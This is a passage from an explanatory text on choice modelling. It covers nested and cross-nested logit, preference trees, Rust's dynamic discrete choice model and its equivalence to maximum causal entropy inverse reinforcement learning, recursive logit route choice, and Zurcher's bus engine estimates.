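McFadden recommended the method because each step involves fewer options and parameters, though it loses some efficiency. The loss arises because the first step ignores the mornings when she drives, even though driving whenever both buses are slow would be evidence about θ_time. When several nests contain more than one option, each of those nests also yields its own estimate of the same weight, and the procedure doesn't make these estimates agree.

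The log-sum used in the second step is calculated from estimated weights, so it contains their errors. The ordinary formula for standard errors ignores this and will usually make λ look more precise than it is. Early studies got the correction wrong, and McFadden credits Takeshi Amemiya with fixing it. Joint estimation avoids the problem and is the method used in current software, such as Stata's *nlogit* command.

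### Two formulas with the same name

Koppelman and Wen (1998), in *Alternative nested logit models*, warned that researchers were calling two different models nested logit, often without realising it. One is McFadden's, derived above. The other, the *non-normalised* nested logit, uses e^(V_i) inside the nest where McFadden's formula has e^(V_i/λ), but still multiplies the log-sum by λ.

The omission matters because utility has no natural zero. Adding 1 to the utility of the car and of both buses should not change the predicted shares, and McFadden's formula keeps them the same because every inclusive value rises by 1. In the non-normalised formula with λ = 0.5 for the buses and 1 for the car, the car's term rises by 1 but the bus nest's rises by only 0.5, so the predicted share of drivers rises from 41 to 54 per cent. For the same reason, a single weight on time implies that a minute on the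 bus reduces utility by half as much as a minute in the car, although the analyst meant the weight to be the same for both.

Specialists have argued about how much this difference matters. Andrew Daly replied to Koppelman and Wen in *Alternative tree logit models* (2001), and David Hensher and William Greene set out the conditions for a sound normalisation in *Specification and estimation of the nested logit model*. Aboutaleb, Ben-Akiva and Jaillet (2020), in *Learning Structure in Nested Logit Models*, describe the two models as equivalent apart from the normalisation of the scales. The two are equivalent if all nests have the same λ or if each nest has its own set of weights, because the analyst can then rescale the weights to turn one formula into the other. No rescaling works when nests with different λs share one weight on time or money, which is the usual case when the analyst wants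 a single value of time. Stata fitted the non-normalised version until version 10 and still offers it as an option, so anyone reading older results has to check which formula produced them.

### When λ is above 1

A λ between 0 and 1 guarantees that the model is consistent with utility maximisation. Estimates are often above 1, which can lead to odd predictions. Suppose 20 per cent of commuters take the blue bus, 80 per cent drive, and λ = 2. When an identical red bus is introduced, the formula gives the bus nest half of all trips and each bus 25 per cent, so the blue bus gains passengers when a competitor arrives. No population of utility maximisers could behave this way, because anyone who preferred the car to the blue bus would still prefer it after the red bus arrived.

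Values above 1 are not always impossible, however. Kovach and Tserenjigmid (2021), in *Behavioral Foundations of Nested Stochastic Choice and Nested Logit*, point to earlier work showing that such a model can still agree with utility maximisation. The limit follows from the formula. Making the red bus more attractive draws people into the nest and also draws them away from the blue bus, and utility maximisation requires the net effect on the blue bus to be zero or negative. Differentiating the probability of the blue bus shows that this holds when

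λ_m ≤ 1 / (1 − P(nest m)).

A nest that attracts 60 per cent of choices can therefore have a λ of up to 2.5, and one that attracts 10 per cent can have a λ of up to about 1.1. Nests with three or more options must satisfy further conditions. If λ is at most 1, the model is consistent for every possible set of utilities. If λ is above 1, the model is consistent only over the range of utilities where the bound holds, and a forecast that shrinks the nest's share can leave that range.

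### Choosing the tree

Analysts usually draw the nests as a tree, with the options as its leaves. A tree can have several levels, for example with a nest for walking and cycling inside a larger nest of unpaid modes. In that case, λ must be no larger for an inner nest than for the nest that contains it. The tree is an assumption, and the estimated weights depend on it.

Sometimes prior knowledge suggests an obvious tree, as with dwellings inside communities. More often, analysts propose a few plausible trees and compare their likelihoods. However, a tree that improves the likelihood can still conflict with utility maximisation. This happened with a well-known data set on 210 non-business travellers between Sydney, Canberra and Melbourne, who could go by car, train, bus or plane. Heiss put train and bus in one nest and car and plane in another, which raised the log-likelihood from −201 to −165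 compared with conditional logit. The λ for public transport was 0.54, which implies a correlation of 0.71. But the λ for car and plane was 4.88, which by the bound above is compatible with utility maximisation only for travellers with at least an 80 per cent chance of going by car or plane.

Kohli and Jedidi had the same problem with these data, using a different set of features. Separating public from private transport gave a better fit than separating ground from air, but with λs above 1. Once they held the λs between 0 and 1, the tree fitted no better than conditional logit. They chose a tree that separates ground from air, with train and car in a smaller nest inside the ground nest. Likelihood-ratio tests favoured each of these steps, but nested logit predicted slightly worse than conditional logit. When they fitted the models to 90 per cent of the travellers and predicted the choices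 of the rest, over a hundred random splits, nested logit picked the right mode 70.3 per cent of the time and conditional logit 73.3 per cent.

Trying every tree soon becomes impractical. Aboutaleb and colleagues count 2,712 possible trees for just six options. Their algorithm searches for the best tree by fitting θ and the λs for one tree, then using the slope of the likelihood to pick a promising tree to try next. It uses data held back from the fitting to decide how many nests and levels to allow. The search can miss the best tree because the likelihood has more than one peak. It also needs a lot of data. In simulations with eight options, it found the true tree in all 35 trials with 25,000 choices. With 5,000 choices, it missed nests so often that its estimates of correlations that were truly 0.5 averaged between 0.14 and 0.25.

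Aboutaleb and colleagues then applied the algorithm to 8,936 work trips from a Massachusetts travel survey, with six modes of transport. On the held-back trips, the learned tree had a negative log-likelihood of 1,874, compared with 1,883 for conditional logit (lower is better). Two trees that an analyst might draw by intuition did worse than conditional logit, at 1,887 and 1,888. One grouped walking with cycling and driving with car-pooling, and the other separated shared from unshared transport. After some simplification, the learned tree has driving, public transport, walking and cycling in one nest, with walking and cycling in a smaller nest inside it. The two kinds of car-pooling stand alone.

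The evidence for the learned tree is weaker than Aboutaleb and colleagues suggest when they call its fit much superior. A gap of 9 points over 2,234 trips means that the learned tree gave the chosen mode a probability about 0.4 per cent higher on average. The same held-back trips were also used to choose the number of nests and levels, which biases the comparison in favour of the learned tree. On the full data set, the tree of shared and unshared modes fitted slightly better than the learned one, at 7,487 against 7,492.

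An earlier algorithm, by Austin Benson, Ravi Kumar and Andrew Tomkins (2016), builds the tree from violations of IIA. Adding the red bus changes the odds between the car and the blue bus, but adding the car doesn't change the odds between the buses, so the buses belong together. Repeating this test over many sets of options yields a complete tree. Tomkins reports in *When Big Data Meets Discrete Choice* that the method is provably optimal when an oracle supplies the choice probabilities. The team adapted it for sparse real data and applied it to clicks on types of Japanese restaurant, genres played on the music site last.fm, and transport choices.

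Aboutaleb and colleagues object that such tests treat the tree as a property of the options alone. The draw ε is whatever the analyst's θ·x leaves out, so the right tree also depends on which features are in the model. For example, two routes over the same bridge belong in one nest if the analyst has no data on the bridge's traffic. If that traffic is added to x, the routes may no longer share any unobserved factors, in which case they don't need a nest.

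Kovach and Tserenjigmid also use IIA violations to find nests, without estimating a full model. For every pair of options, their method measures how much the relative odds change as the rest of the choice set changes, and it groups the pairs whose odds barely change. This leaves at most as many candidate groupings as there are options. The method then scores each grouping, penalising violations of IIA within nests and between them. Without the second penalty, it would split nests too finely. In simulations with six options in two nests, the method found the right grouping in every trial with small errors and in 391 of 400 trials with the largest errors. It requires data on many different choice sets, so a year of choices among the same three options isn't enough.

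### Options that belong to several groups

A tree puts each option in exactly one nest at each level, but some options belong in more than one. Drive-and-ride, for example, shares unseen traffic with driving and unseen delays with the train. *Cross-nested logit* lets it belong partly to both nests. The analyst gives each option i a share α_im in each nest m, with its shares adding up to 1, and replaces e^(V_i) in nest m with α_im e^(V_i). An option's probability is the sum of P(nest) × P(option | nest) over its nests.

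Suppose driving, the train and drive-and-ride have equal visible utility, drive-and-ride belongs half to each nest, and λ = 0.5 for both nests. Inside the car nest, driving has weight 1^(1/0.5) = 1 and drive-and-ride has weight 0.5^(1/0.5) = 0.25. Driving therefore has 80 per cent of the probability within the car nest, and the train has 80 per cent within the other nest. Each nest has probability one half, so the overall shares are 40 per cent for driving, 40 per cent for the train and 20 per cent for drive-and-ride. Conditional logit would give each option a third.

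The usual cross-nested model has one λ for all nests. In *The generalized nested logit model*, Wen and Koppelman let λ differ between nests and found that this fitted intercity travel data significantly better than either nested or cross-nested logit. Kovach and Tserenjigmid prove that if the analyst may freely choose the nests, shares and λs, including λs above 1, cross-nested logit can reproduce any pattern of choice probabilities, even one that no utility maximiser could produce. The model therefore makes testable predictions only if the analyst restricts those choices. Keeping λ at or below 1 rules out some patterns, but Fosgerau, McFadden and Bierlaire showed in 2013 that the restricted model can still approximate any random utility model arbitrarily closely, so a good fit is not evidence that the nests are real.

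### Does the tree show the order of decisions?

In the derivation, the commuter sees all three utilities at once and takes the highest. Writing the choice probability as P(nest) × P(option | nest) does not imply that she first decides between bus and car and then picks a bus. As Heiss notes, the rules of conditional probability allow an analyst to split up the probabilities of any model in this way.

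A process with stages can produce the same numbers, though. In *elimination by aspects*, a theory the psychologist Amos Tversky proposed in 1972, a person picks a desirable aspect at random, with more important aspects more likely to be picked, and discards every option that lacks it. She repeats this until one option remains. If the aspects form a tree, the model is a *preference tree*. For example, the car might have an aspect of weight 1, the buses a shared aspect of weight 0.586, and each bus an aspect of its own, such as its colour, of weight 0.414. The weights total 2.414, so she picks the car's aspect with probability 1/2.414 = 0.414. She chooses the blue bus if she picks that bus's own aspect, or if she picks the shared aspect and then blue over red, so its probability is 0.172 + 0.121 = 0.293. These are exactly the nested logit probabilities for λ = 0.5.

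Kohli and Jedidi prove that, for any given choice set, every nested logit has a preference tree with the same probabilities, and vice versa. This is consistent with Kovach and Tserenjigmid's statement that the two models are disjoint, which concerns behaviour across choice sets. The weights above also match nested logit when there is only one bus, but not when a third identical bus is added. Nested logit then gives the car 36.6 per cent and the preference tree gives it 35.4. An analyst would need a great many choices to detect such a difference.

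Preference trees and nested logit can differ more when utilities depend on features. If a preference tree with simple weights on time and cost generated the data, nested logit would match it only if λ varied with time and cost. For the Australian travellers, Kohli and Jedidi's two models had the same log-likelihood without features. With features and 11 parameters each, the preference tree reached a log-likelihood of −151 and nested logit −169, and the preference tree predicted 81.6 per cent of the held-out choices correctly, against 70.3 for nested logit. This is some evidence for elimination over the simple nested logit, but it comes from one small sample and doesn't establish an order of decisions. Tversky and Shmuel Sattath had shown in 1979 that free elimination on a preference tree gives the same probabilities as working down the tree stage by stage. In free elimination, she may settle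 on the blue bus at once without considering buses as a group. They thought free elimination more likely for choosing a restaurant or a film, and fixed stages more likely where the choice has a natural sequence, such as deciding to fly before looking at the flights.

The nested logit formula can also be derived from a model of learning. In *Nested Replicator Dynamics, Nested Logit Choice, and Similarity-Based Learning*, Mertikopoulos and Sandholm (2024) study a population in which people mostly compare themselves with others who use similar options, and copy them when they are doing better. The share of people using each option then changes over time as it would if each person applied nested logit to the payoffs accumulated so far. In this model, the nests describe whom people compare themselves with.

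Kovach and Tserenjigmid's axioms describe only the choices, not the process behind them. Two options are similar if the odds between them never depend on what else is available. Under the main axiom, adding an option x leaves the odds between a and b unchanged whenever x is similar to both or to neither. If there are at least three options that are all dissimilar to one another, choices satisfy this axiom exactly when the options fall into nests, with a softmax inside each nest and a choice between nests that depends on some value for each nest.

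The same two properties, IIA within nests and no influence from third nests, don't fully define nested logit, although textbooks often use them as its definition. They allow the value of a nest to be almost anything. For example, it could depend only on the nest's most eye-catching member, as when an expensive model draws shoppers to a brand and they then buy its cheaper one. Nested logit also needs an axiom that ties the value of a nest to the sum of its members' attractiveness, raised to the power λ. Both axioms concern only how the odds respond to changes in the choice set, so even an analyst who confirmed them perfectly couldn't tell whether the commuter compares all three options at once or decides on the bus first.

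## Modelling choices that affect later choices

Conditional logit and nested logit assume that an option's utility depends on its own features and that choosing it has no later consequences. If a choice does have later consequences, both models can still fit the data, but the fitted utilities no longer measure how much people like the options.

Suppose an evening course lowers a worker's utility by 1 now, raises it by 3 next period through higher pay, and has no effect after that. With γ = 0.9 and μ = 1, the action value of taking the course exceeds that of skipping it by −1 + 0.9 × 3 = 1.7, so she takes it with probability 1 / (1 + e^(−1.7)), or 85 per cent. A static logit fitted to such choices gives the course a utility of +1.7, so the analyst reports that people enjoy it, although its immediate reward is −1.

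The figure of 1.7 is a correct estimate of the difference in action values, and it predicts well as long as the pay rise stays the same. If employers cut the rise to 1 unit, the difference falls to −0.1 and 48 per cent take the course. The static model still predicts 85 per cent, because the course itself hasn't changed.

In the real case of Zurcher's bus engines, γ = 0 would mean that he cared only about the current month. Apart from unseen factors, he would then pay $8,000 for an overhaul only if it saved about that much in running costs that month. Ferrall (2021), in *Was Harold Zurcher Myopic After All?*, recounts that Rust's data "clearly reject" this hypothesis in favour of a monthly γ of 0.9999. When Ferrall re-ran the estimation after resolving discrepancies in how the data had been processed, the estimates changed modestly and the p-values hardly changed.

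### Rust's three assumptions

In Rust's model, the state s is the mileage since the last engine replacement. Each month Zurcher either keeps the engine and gets a reward of minus that month's expected operating cost, or pays for a replacement and starts again from zero miles. The operating cost combines normal running costs with the expected cost of breakdowns. Rust had no records of either, so he could estimate only their sum.

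Zurcher also sees things that the analyst doesn't, such as an odd engine noise or a workshop backlog. These are the shocks, ε. Without further assumptions, the value of his position depends on both s and ε. Some shocks may last for months, so the analyst would have to average over every history of noises and backlogs that Zurcher could have seen. Rust avoided this with three assumptions, which the economist Iskhakov calls additive separability, conditional independence and extreme value.

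Additive separability means that the reward for action a is r(s, a) + ε(a), with one shock per action. A shock such as a backlog can make replacement less attractive this month, but it can't change how much a dollar of running costs matters. The decision therefore keeps the form of a random utility model.

Conditional independence restricts how the state and the shocks change:

p(s′, ε′ | s, ε, a) = g(ε′ | s′) p(s′ | s, a).

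The next state depends on the current state and action but not on the current shocks, and the next shocks depend only on the next state. An engine that knocks this month is therefore no more likely to knock next month than any other engine that reaches the same mileage. This assumption is often unrealistic, and a later section covers what happens when it fails. But it makes the expected future depend only on the current state and action, so the analyst has to find one value per mileage instead of one for every combination of mileage and shocks. Caltech's *Lecture notes* on Rust's paper show that the likelihood also splits into the probability of each choice given the state and the probability of each change of state. The analyst can therefore estimate how fast mileage builds up before knowing anything about Zurcher's preferences, and then use his choices to estimate those preferences.

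The extreme value assumption is that the shocks are independent Gumbel draws with scale μ, shifted here to have mean zero. This assumption replaces integrals with closed-form formulas, as it does in conditional logit.

### The soft Bellman equation

Let V(s) be the value of arriving in state s before seeing that month's shocks. By conditional independence, the action value contains no ε:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ p(s′|s, a) V(s′).

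Once Zurcher sees the shocks, he takes the action with the highest Q(s, a) + ε(a). This is conditional logit with Q in place of θ·x, so the formula for the expected utility of the best option applies:

V(s) = μ ln Σ_a e^(Q(s, a)/μ).

Substituting the first equation into the second gives the *soft Bellman equation*,

V(s) = μ ln Σ_a exp{ [ r(s, a) + γ Σ p(s′|s, a) V(s′) ] / μ },

and the choice probabilities are a softmax over action values:

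π(a|s) = e^(Q(s, a)/μ) / Σ_b e^(Q(s, b)/μ) = e^((Q(s, a) − V(s))/μ).

The equation is "soft" because the log-sum is a smoothed maximum. It lies between the highest action value and that value plus μ times the logarithm of the number of actions. As μ approaches 0, the equation becomes the ordinary Bellman equation, in which the person always takes the best visible action.

This V includes the shocks as well as the visible rewards. When a person chooses an action, its shock averages −μ ln π(a|s), which is positive because people tend to choose an action when its shock is favourable. In the course example, the average is 0.17 when the worker takes the course and 1.87 when she skips it. The second is larger because she skips the course only when unobserved factors strongly favour skipping.

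V appears on both sides of the equation, so the analyst can start from any guess and repeatedly compute the right-hand side, using each result as the next guess. Kang gives the proof that this works when γ is below 1. If two guesses differ by at most Δ in every state, their log-sums also differ by at most Δ, and discounting reduces the difference to at most γΔ. The guesses therefore converge to a single solution, but convergence can be very slow. At Rust's γ of 0.9999, halving the error can take about 6,900 rounds, which is one reason the choice of algorithm matters.

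### The same equations without shocks

Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010), in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, derived these equations differently, starting from feature totals, such as a commuter's 6,700 minutes of driving, $450 in tolls and 1,700 turns in a year. If the commuter's reward is θ·x, any policy with the same expected totals gives her the same expected reward, whatever θ is. Many policies have the same expected totals, so the analyst needs a rule for choosing one.

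The rule is to choose the policy with the greatest *causal entropy*,

H(π) = E[ −Σ_t γ^t ln π(a_t|s_t) ],

which measures how unpredictable her actions are, given what she has seen up to each point. The chosen policy is as random as the totals allow, so it adds as little as possible to what the analyst knows. Ziebart and colleagues worked without discounting. The version with γ is from Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*.

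To maximise entropy subject to the totals, attach a multiplier to each total and call the multipliers θ. For a given θ the observed totals are constants, so the policy must maximise

E[ Σ_t γ^t ( θ·x(s_t, a_t) − ln π(a_t|s_t) ) ].

At the last decision, Q(a) is θ·x, and the policy maximises Σ_a π(a) (Q(a) − ln π(a)) subject to the probabilities adding up to 1. Setting the derivatives to zero makes Q(a) − ln π(a) the same for every action, so π(a) is proportional to e^(Q(a)). Substituting this into the sum gives a maximum of ln Σ_a e^(Q(a)), which is the value of the last state. One step earlier, the action value is θ·x plus γ times the expected value of the next state, and the same argument applies. Repeating it back to the first decision gives Rust's softmax and soft Bellman equation, with μ = 1 and r = θ·x.

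The analyst then adjusts θ until the policy's expected totals equal the observed ones. Ziebart and colleagues show that the gradient to follow is the observed totals minus the expected totals. The gradient in conditional logit has the same form, but uses the features of single options instead of totals over whole sequences.

Choosing the policy with the greatest causal entropy can also be justified as a way of making predictions. Suppose the analyst knows only the feature totals and the transition probabilities, and an adversary picks the true behaviour from everything consistent with them. That policy then has the smallest worst-case loss, where the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the policy gave to the person's actual choices. This guarantee about prediction holds even if the person isn't maximising anything.

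Ziebart and colleagues simulated five deliberately imperfect attempts at hovering a helicopter and learned a cost function from them. An older method, which looks for costs that make the demonstrations optimal, did poorly because, under any cost function, the optimal flight had different features from the demonstrations. The best controller under the costs learned by maximum causal entropy hovered at least as well as the demonstrations, and often better. This success was partly because the model assumed quadratic costs, and the true costs were quadratic.

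The restriction to what the commuter has already seen matters when outcomes are uncertain. In the first section's example, the bridge leads to an 8-minute trip with probability 0.7 and a 22-minute trip with probability 0.3, while the river road reliably takes 11 minutes. With a reward of −1 per minute and μ = 1, the action values are −12.2 and −11, so the soft Bellman equation gives the bridge a probability of 23 per cent. A shortcut is to weight each complete path by its chance of occurring times the exponential of its total reward. The weights are then 0.7e^(−8) + 0.3e^(−22) for the bridge and e^(−11) for the river road, which gives the bridge a probability of 93 per cent. Gleave and Toyer explain that this formula in effect lets a person secure good luck at a "log cost". Here the commuter could guarantee clear streets by giving up −ln 0.7 in utility, equivalent to 0.36 minutes of travel.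 The taxi model of 2008 avoided the problem by treating the outcome of every turn as certain, which makes the two formulas agree.

### What is equivalent and what isn't

Kang states the equivalence as a theorem about two models with the same states, actions, transition probabilities, rewards and γ. If the shocks in one model are independent Gumbel draws with mean zero and scale 1, and the other model gives entropy a weight of 1, then both have the same Q, policy and distribution of recorded trajectories. For shocks of scale μ, the matching entropy weight is μ. A non-zero mean only adds a constant to every action value, which leaves the policy unchanged.

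Mai and Jaillet (2020), in *A Relation Analysis of Markov Decision Process Frameworks*, prove a similar result for problems without a final period. They credit the version with a final period to Stefano Ermon and colleagues, who in 2015 modelled the movements of migrating herders in East Africa. Mai and Jaillet also show that the equivalence does not extend to models with other kinds of shocks, which form a strictly broader family. If the shocks are correlated across actions, as in nested logit, behaviour can respond to changes in reward in ways that no entropy bonus reproduces. Every such model is instead equivalent to one that replaces entropy with some other concave function of the policy. The difference shows only when rewards change, because an analyst who is free to choose the rewards can make a model with independent Gumbel shocks match any single policy that gives every action a positive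 probability.

Equivalent models can still give different estimates of θ. Gleave and Toyer show that, for linear rewards, matching the discounted totals is the same as maximising a likelihood in which the choice at step t has weight γ^t. Economists usually weight every recorded choice equally. If γ is below 1, the two methods can therefore give different estimates from the same records, although both should approach the true θ in large samples if the model is correct. Gleave and Toyer's proof also treats the observed transitions as matching the assumed probabilities exactly, which is only approximately true in a finite sample.

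In Rust's model, the weights θ describe a person's preferences from the start, whereas in the entropy derivation they start as multipliers that force the totals to match. The entropy procedure would return such multipliers even for someone who followed a fixed habit. Gleave and Toyer say that the resemblance to the Bellman equations makes it "(somewhat) justified" to interpret the multipliers as reward weights. Deriving the same formula both ways doesn't strengthen the case for that interpretation, because the entropy derivation provides no evidence about why people act as they do.

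### Why the choices look random

The worker takes the course 85 per cent of the time, and the other 15 per cent has several possible explanations. In Rust's model, she skips it when something the analyst can't see, such as a sick child at home, makes skipping the better choice.

Taken literally, the entropy term means that people like to vary what they do. Rawat and Rust doubt this, because it isn't clear why people would care about the randomness of their behaviour apart from its results. A more plausible interpretation is that acting randomly is the easy default and controlling one's actions takes effort. The same term can represent this effort, because entropy equals a constant minus a measure of how far the policy is from choosing uniformly at random.

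A third explanation is that paying attention takes effort. The economists Filip Matějka and Alisdair McKay (2015) modelled a person who doesn't know what the options are worth and decides how much to find out before choosing. Rawat and Rust explain that if the effort of gathering information is measured by entropy, the best strategy leads to choice probabilities of the softmax form. They caution that this models a single choice. In a sequence, the worker would also learn from experience, so her current beliefs about each option would have to be part of the state.

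Finally, the course may be better for her every time, and she chooses something else by mistake on 15 per cent of occasions.

All of these explanations can fit the data on the course equally well, because she has the same choices afterwards whether or not she takes it, but they have different implications for how well off she is. The table compares a free choice with a compulsory course and with a lottery that sends her on it 85 per cent of the time. The value of never taking the course is set at 0.

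| Reason for the randomness | Free choice | Compulsory course | Lottery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factors the analyst can't see | 1.87 | 1.70 | 1.44 |
| A taste for variety | 1.87 | 1.70 | 1.87 |
| Costly attention | 1.44 minus the cost of attention | 1.70 | 1.44 |
| Mistakes | 1.44 | 1.70 | 1.44 |

The visible part of her utility from a free choice is 0.85 × 1.7, or about 1.44. The log-sum, ln(1 + e^1.7) = 1.87, is 0.43 higher, and this difference is the entropy of her choice. In Rust's model, the 0.43 is the benefit of skipping the course on the right evenings, which a lottery loses because its outcome doesn't depend on whether her child is sick. If her choices vary because she likes variety, a lottery is as good as choosing, and if they vary because she makes mistakes, the 0.43 isn't a benefit.

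Making the course compulsory would therefore leave her worse off by 0.17 if unseen factors explain her choices, and better off by 0.26 if mistakes do. More data on the same choice can't show which explanation is right. If the effort of paying attention explains her choices, the government has less reason to intervene than the table suggests, because the 1.70 assumes that the course really is the better option. If the worker was unsure of that, she could have adopted the rule "always go" herself and saved the effort of deciding. Forcing the rule on her can't improve on the strategy she chose, on average over the cases she might face.

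The ratio of two weights and the predicted response to a higher fee are the same in every row, so the explanation matters less for those questions. The conclusions differ when a policy adds or removes options, because the log-sum counts every additional option as a benefit.

For the same reason, treating randomness as mistakes can change the predictions when one choice leads to another. Suppose the course brings no pay rise but qualifies the worker for a second job with the same visible reward as her present one. In Rust's model, the second job adds ln 2, or 0.69, to the value of the next period, because she will take whichever job has the better shock. With a cost of 1 and γ = 0.9, she takes the course 41 per cent of the time. If her choices are random only because she makes mistakes, the second job adds nothing. Bayesian IRL, which Deepak Ramachandran and Eyal Amir proposed in 2007, follows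 this second approach and predicts that she takes the course 27 per cent of the time. Rawat and Rust point out that it applies the softmax to ordinary Bellman values, which assume that the person will choose perfectly from the next step on. An analyst who knows the rewards could use data on such choices to tell the two models apart, but one who doesn't may be able to fit both by adjusting the cost of the course.

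### Choosing a route one road at a time

On a road network where every turn has a certain outcome, the soft Bellman equation becomes much easier to solve. Mogens Fosgerau, Emma Frejinger and Anders Karlström used this fact in 2013 to build the *recursive logit* model of route choice. Zimmermann and Frejinger (2020), in *A tutorial on recursive models for analyzing and predicting path choice behavior*, explain how it works. The state is the road segment a traveller is on, so the reward r(a|k) of moving from segment k to segment a can depend on the angle of the turn. There is no discounting, and the destination is a final state with value 0. The soft Bellman equation is then

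V(k) = μ ln Σ_a e^((r(a|k) + V(a))/μ),

where the sum runs over the segments that a traveller can enter from k. Writing z(k) = e^(V(k)/μ) turns it into

z(k) = Σ_a e^(r(a|k)/μ) z(a), with z = 1 at the destination.

This is a linear system with one unknown per segment, and a computer can solve it directly. Solving it once gives the values for every origin with the same destination. With discounting or uncertain transitions, the unknowns would be raised to powers and the system would no longer be linear.

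The probability of a route is the product of the probabilities of its steps. Each step contributes e^((r + V(next) − V(current))/μ). When the steps are multiplied, every intermediate V cancels, which leaves

P(route) = e^(total reward/μ) / z(origin).

Route probabilities add up to 1, so z(origin) is the sum of e^(total reward/μ) over every route. Recursive logit is therefore identical to a conditional logit over all routes, but the analyst doesn't have to list them.

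Zimmermann and Frejinger work through a small network with four junctions. A traveller at junction 1 can reach junction 4 by a direct road of length 2 or another of length 6. She can also take a road of length 1 to junction 2, and from there either a road of length 2 to junction 4 or a detour of length 3 through junction 3. The reward is minus the length, and μ = 1. Since no road depends on the one before it, one value per junction is enough. Working back from junction 4:

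z(4) = 1
z(3) = e^(−1.5) = 0.223
z(2) = e^(−2) + e^(−1.5) × 0.223 = 0.185
z(1) = e^(−2) + e^(−6) + e^(−1) × 0.185 = 0.206

The short direct road has probability e^(−2) / 0.206, or 66 per cent. The route through junction 2 alone has 24 per cent, the route through junctions 2 and 3 has 9 per cent, and the long direct road has 1 per cent. A logit over the four listed routes gives the same probabilities.

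If the city adds a road of length 1 from junction 3 back to junction 1, the number of routes becomes infinite, because a traveller could circle any number of times, but the linear system still has a solution. One lap has length 3.5 and multiplies a route's weight by e^(−3.5), or 0.03, so 3 per cent of the probability goes to routes with at least one lap and 0.09 per cent to routes with two or more. Some transport researchers object that nobody drives in circles. Zimmermann and Frejinger reply that the probabilities of such routes are tiny in practice, and that an analyst who simulates trips can discard any that contain a loop. However, if a lap barely reduced a route's weight and there were many ways to make one, the sum over routes would be infinite and the model would have no valid solution.

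The usual alternative is to generate a list of plausible routes and fit an ordinary logit to it. Zimmermann and Frejinger tested both methods on simulated trips through a network with 15 possible routes, where the true weight on travel time was −2. With lists of 5 and 8 routes, the estimation failed to converge and gave weights of +3.35 and +2.00, which would mean that travellers preferred longer trips. Lists of 12 and 15 routes gave −2.06 and −2.15, and recursive logit also gave −2.15. The short lists did badly because the analyst added a missing route only for the trips on which someone took it, so these slow routes appeared to be chosen every time they were available.

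In a second simulation, travellers never considered the three worst routes. Recursive logit still included all 15 routes and estimated −2.04. This is reassuring only about bad routes, to which the model assigns a very low probability. The simulation didn't test what happens when travellers are unaware of a good route.

Recursive logit also requires the total reward to be a sum over segments. A daily cap on tolls breaks this rule, because the cost of the next toll road then depends on what the traveller has already paid. The analyst would have to add the amount paid so far to the state, which makes the system larger.

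The value at the origin, V, is the expected utility of the best available route, and transport planners use it to measure *accessibility*, or how well a network serves a trip. Whether V is a good measure depends on why choices look random, since adding a second road identical to the first raises V by μ ln 2 even if travellers gain nothing from having both. V also has the red-bus problem. Because the model is a logit over routes, it treats two routes that differ by a single block as separate options with independent draws. It can therefore greatly overstate how accessible a street grid with many small variations of one route is, and how much traffic the grid will attract.

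## Computing the weights from observed sequences

For any candidate θ, the soft Bellman equation gives the probability of every action in every state, so an analyst can score θ against the recorded choices as in conditional logit. This takes a lot of computation because each new θ changes the value of every future state, and the analyst has to solve for those values again before scoring it. The procedures below differ mainly in how often they solve for the values and in whether they need the transition probabilities. The scale μ is 1 throughout.

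### A loop inside a loop

Rust's procedure is called *nested fixed point*. "Nested" here refers to one loop running inside another, not to nested logit. Its inputs are the recorded states and actions, the features, and a value for γ.

1. Estimate p(s′|s, a) from the recorded changes of state.
2. Pick a starting θ.
3. Inner loop: solve the soft Bellman equation for this θ and compute the policy π.
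4. Outer loop: add up ln π(a|s) over the recorded choices, use the slope to pick a better θ, and go back to step 3 until the total stops rising.

The output is the weight vector θ, with standard errors computed from the curvature of the log-likelihood. In a finite sample, these standard errors need correcting for error in the estimated transition probabilities. The analyst can make the correction by maximising the joint likelihood of choices and transitions.

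Step 3 takes nearly all the computation. Rawat and Rust estimate that one round of repeated substitution takes about |A||S|² operations, for |S| states and |A| actions, and it needs many rounds when γ is close to 1. Newton's method needs only a few rounds, but each takes about |S|³ operations. With 90 states, a Newton round takes 729,000 operations, which is trivial. Adding two more variables with 90 levels each would raise the number of states to 729,000 and the number of operations per round to about 4 × 10¹⁷.

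In 2012, Che-Lin Su and Kenneth Judd proposed dropping the inner loop. Their method lets an optimiser vary θ and the action values together, with the Bellman equation as a constraint, and they reported that it was much faster than the nested method. Rawat and Rust attribute the difference to the slow repeated substitution in the nested version that Su and Judd tested. They say that with Newton's method in the inner loop, the two methods take roughly the same time, and nested fixed point is faster on test problems with large samples. Rust invented the nested method, so he isn't a neutral judge, but the explanation fits the operation counts above.

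### What Zurcher's replacements imply

Rust's study of bus engines is the standard example. For the 37 buses from 1975, the data are monthly odometer readings and the dates of replacements. Rust divided the state s, the mileage since the last replacement, into 90 bins of 5,000 miles. The reward has one part for keeping the engine and one for replacing it:

r(s, keep) = −0.001 θ_m s
r(s, replace) = −θ_R.

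Here θ_m sets how fast running costs rise with mileage, and θ_R is the cost of a replacement. Running costs at zero miles are normalised to zero. A bus stayed in the same mileage bin in 39 per cent of months, moved up one bin in 60 per cent, and moved up two in 1 per cent.

With γ fixed at 0.9999, Rust estimated θ_R at 10.08 (standard error 1.58) and θ_m at 2.29 (standard error 0.64). If θ_R represents the $8,000 price of a replacement, one unit of utility is worth about $794, and each additional 5,000 miles adds $1.82 to the monthly running cost. The table compares these estimates with Rust's for a manager who ignores the future. The dollar figures and replacement chances come from solving the model at each set of estimates.

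| | γ = 0.9999 | γ = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Replacement cost, θ_R | 10.08 | 7.64 |
| Mileage weight, θ_m | 2.29 | 71.5 |
| Extra monthly running cost at 200,000 miles | $73 | $3,000 |
| Monthly chance of replacement at 100,000 miles | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| at 200,000 miles | 1% | 0.8% |
| at 300,000 miles | 3–4% | 3–4% |
| Log-likelihood | −3,304.2 | −3,306.0 |

The two versions predict almost the same replacements, but their estimated running costs differ forty-fold. With γ = 0, a replacement has to pay for itself within the month, so only enormous running costs can explain the replacements. On these 37 buses, a likelihood ratio test narrowly fails to reject γ = 0 at the 5 per cent level. Rust's clear rejection (p < 0.001) comes from pooling 104 buses in four groups.

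The forward-looking estimates also attribute much of the timing of replacements to the shocks. A replacement chance of 1 per cent at 200,000 miles means Zurcher replaces such an engine only when factors outside the data, such as a recent engine failure, favour it by about $3,600. Mileage explains why replacements become more common, but it does little to predict which month Zurcher will pick.

### Backward and forward passes

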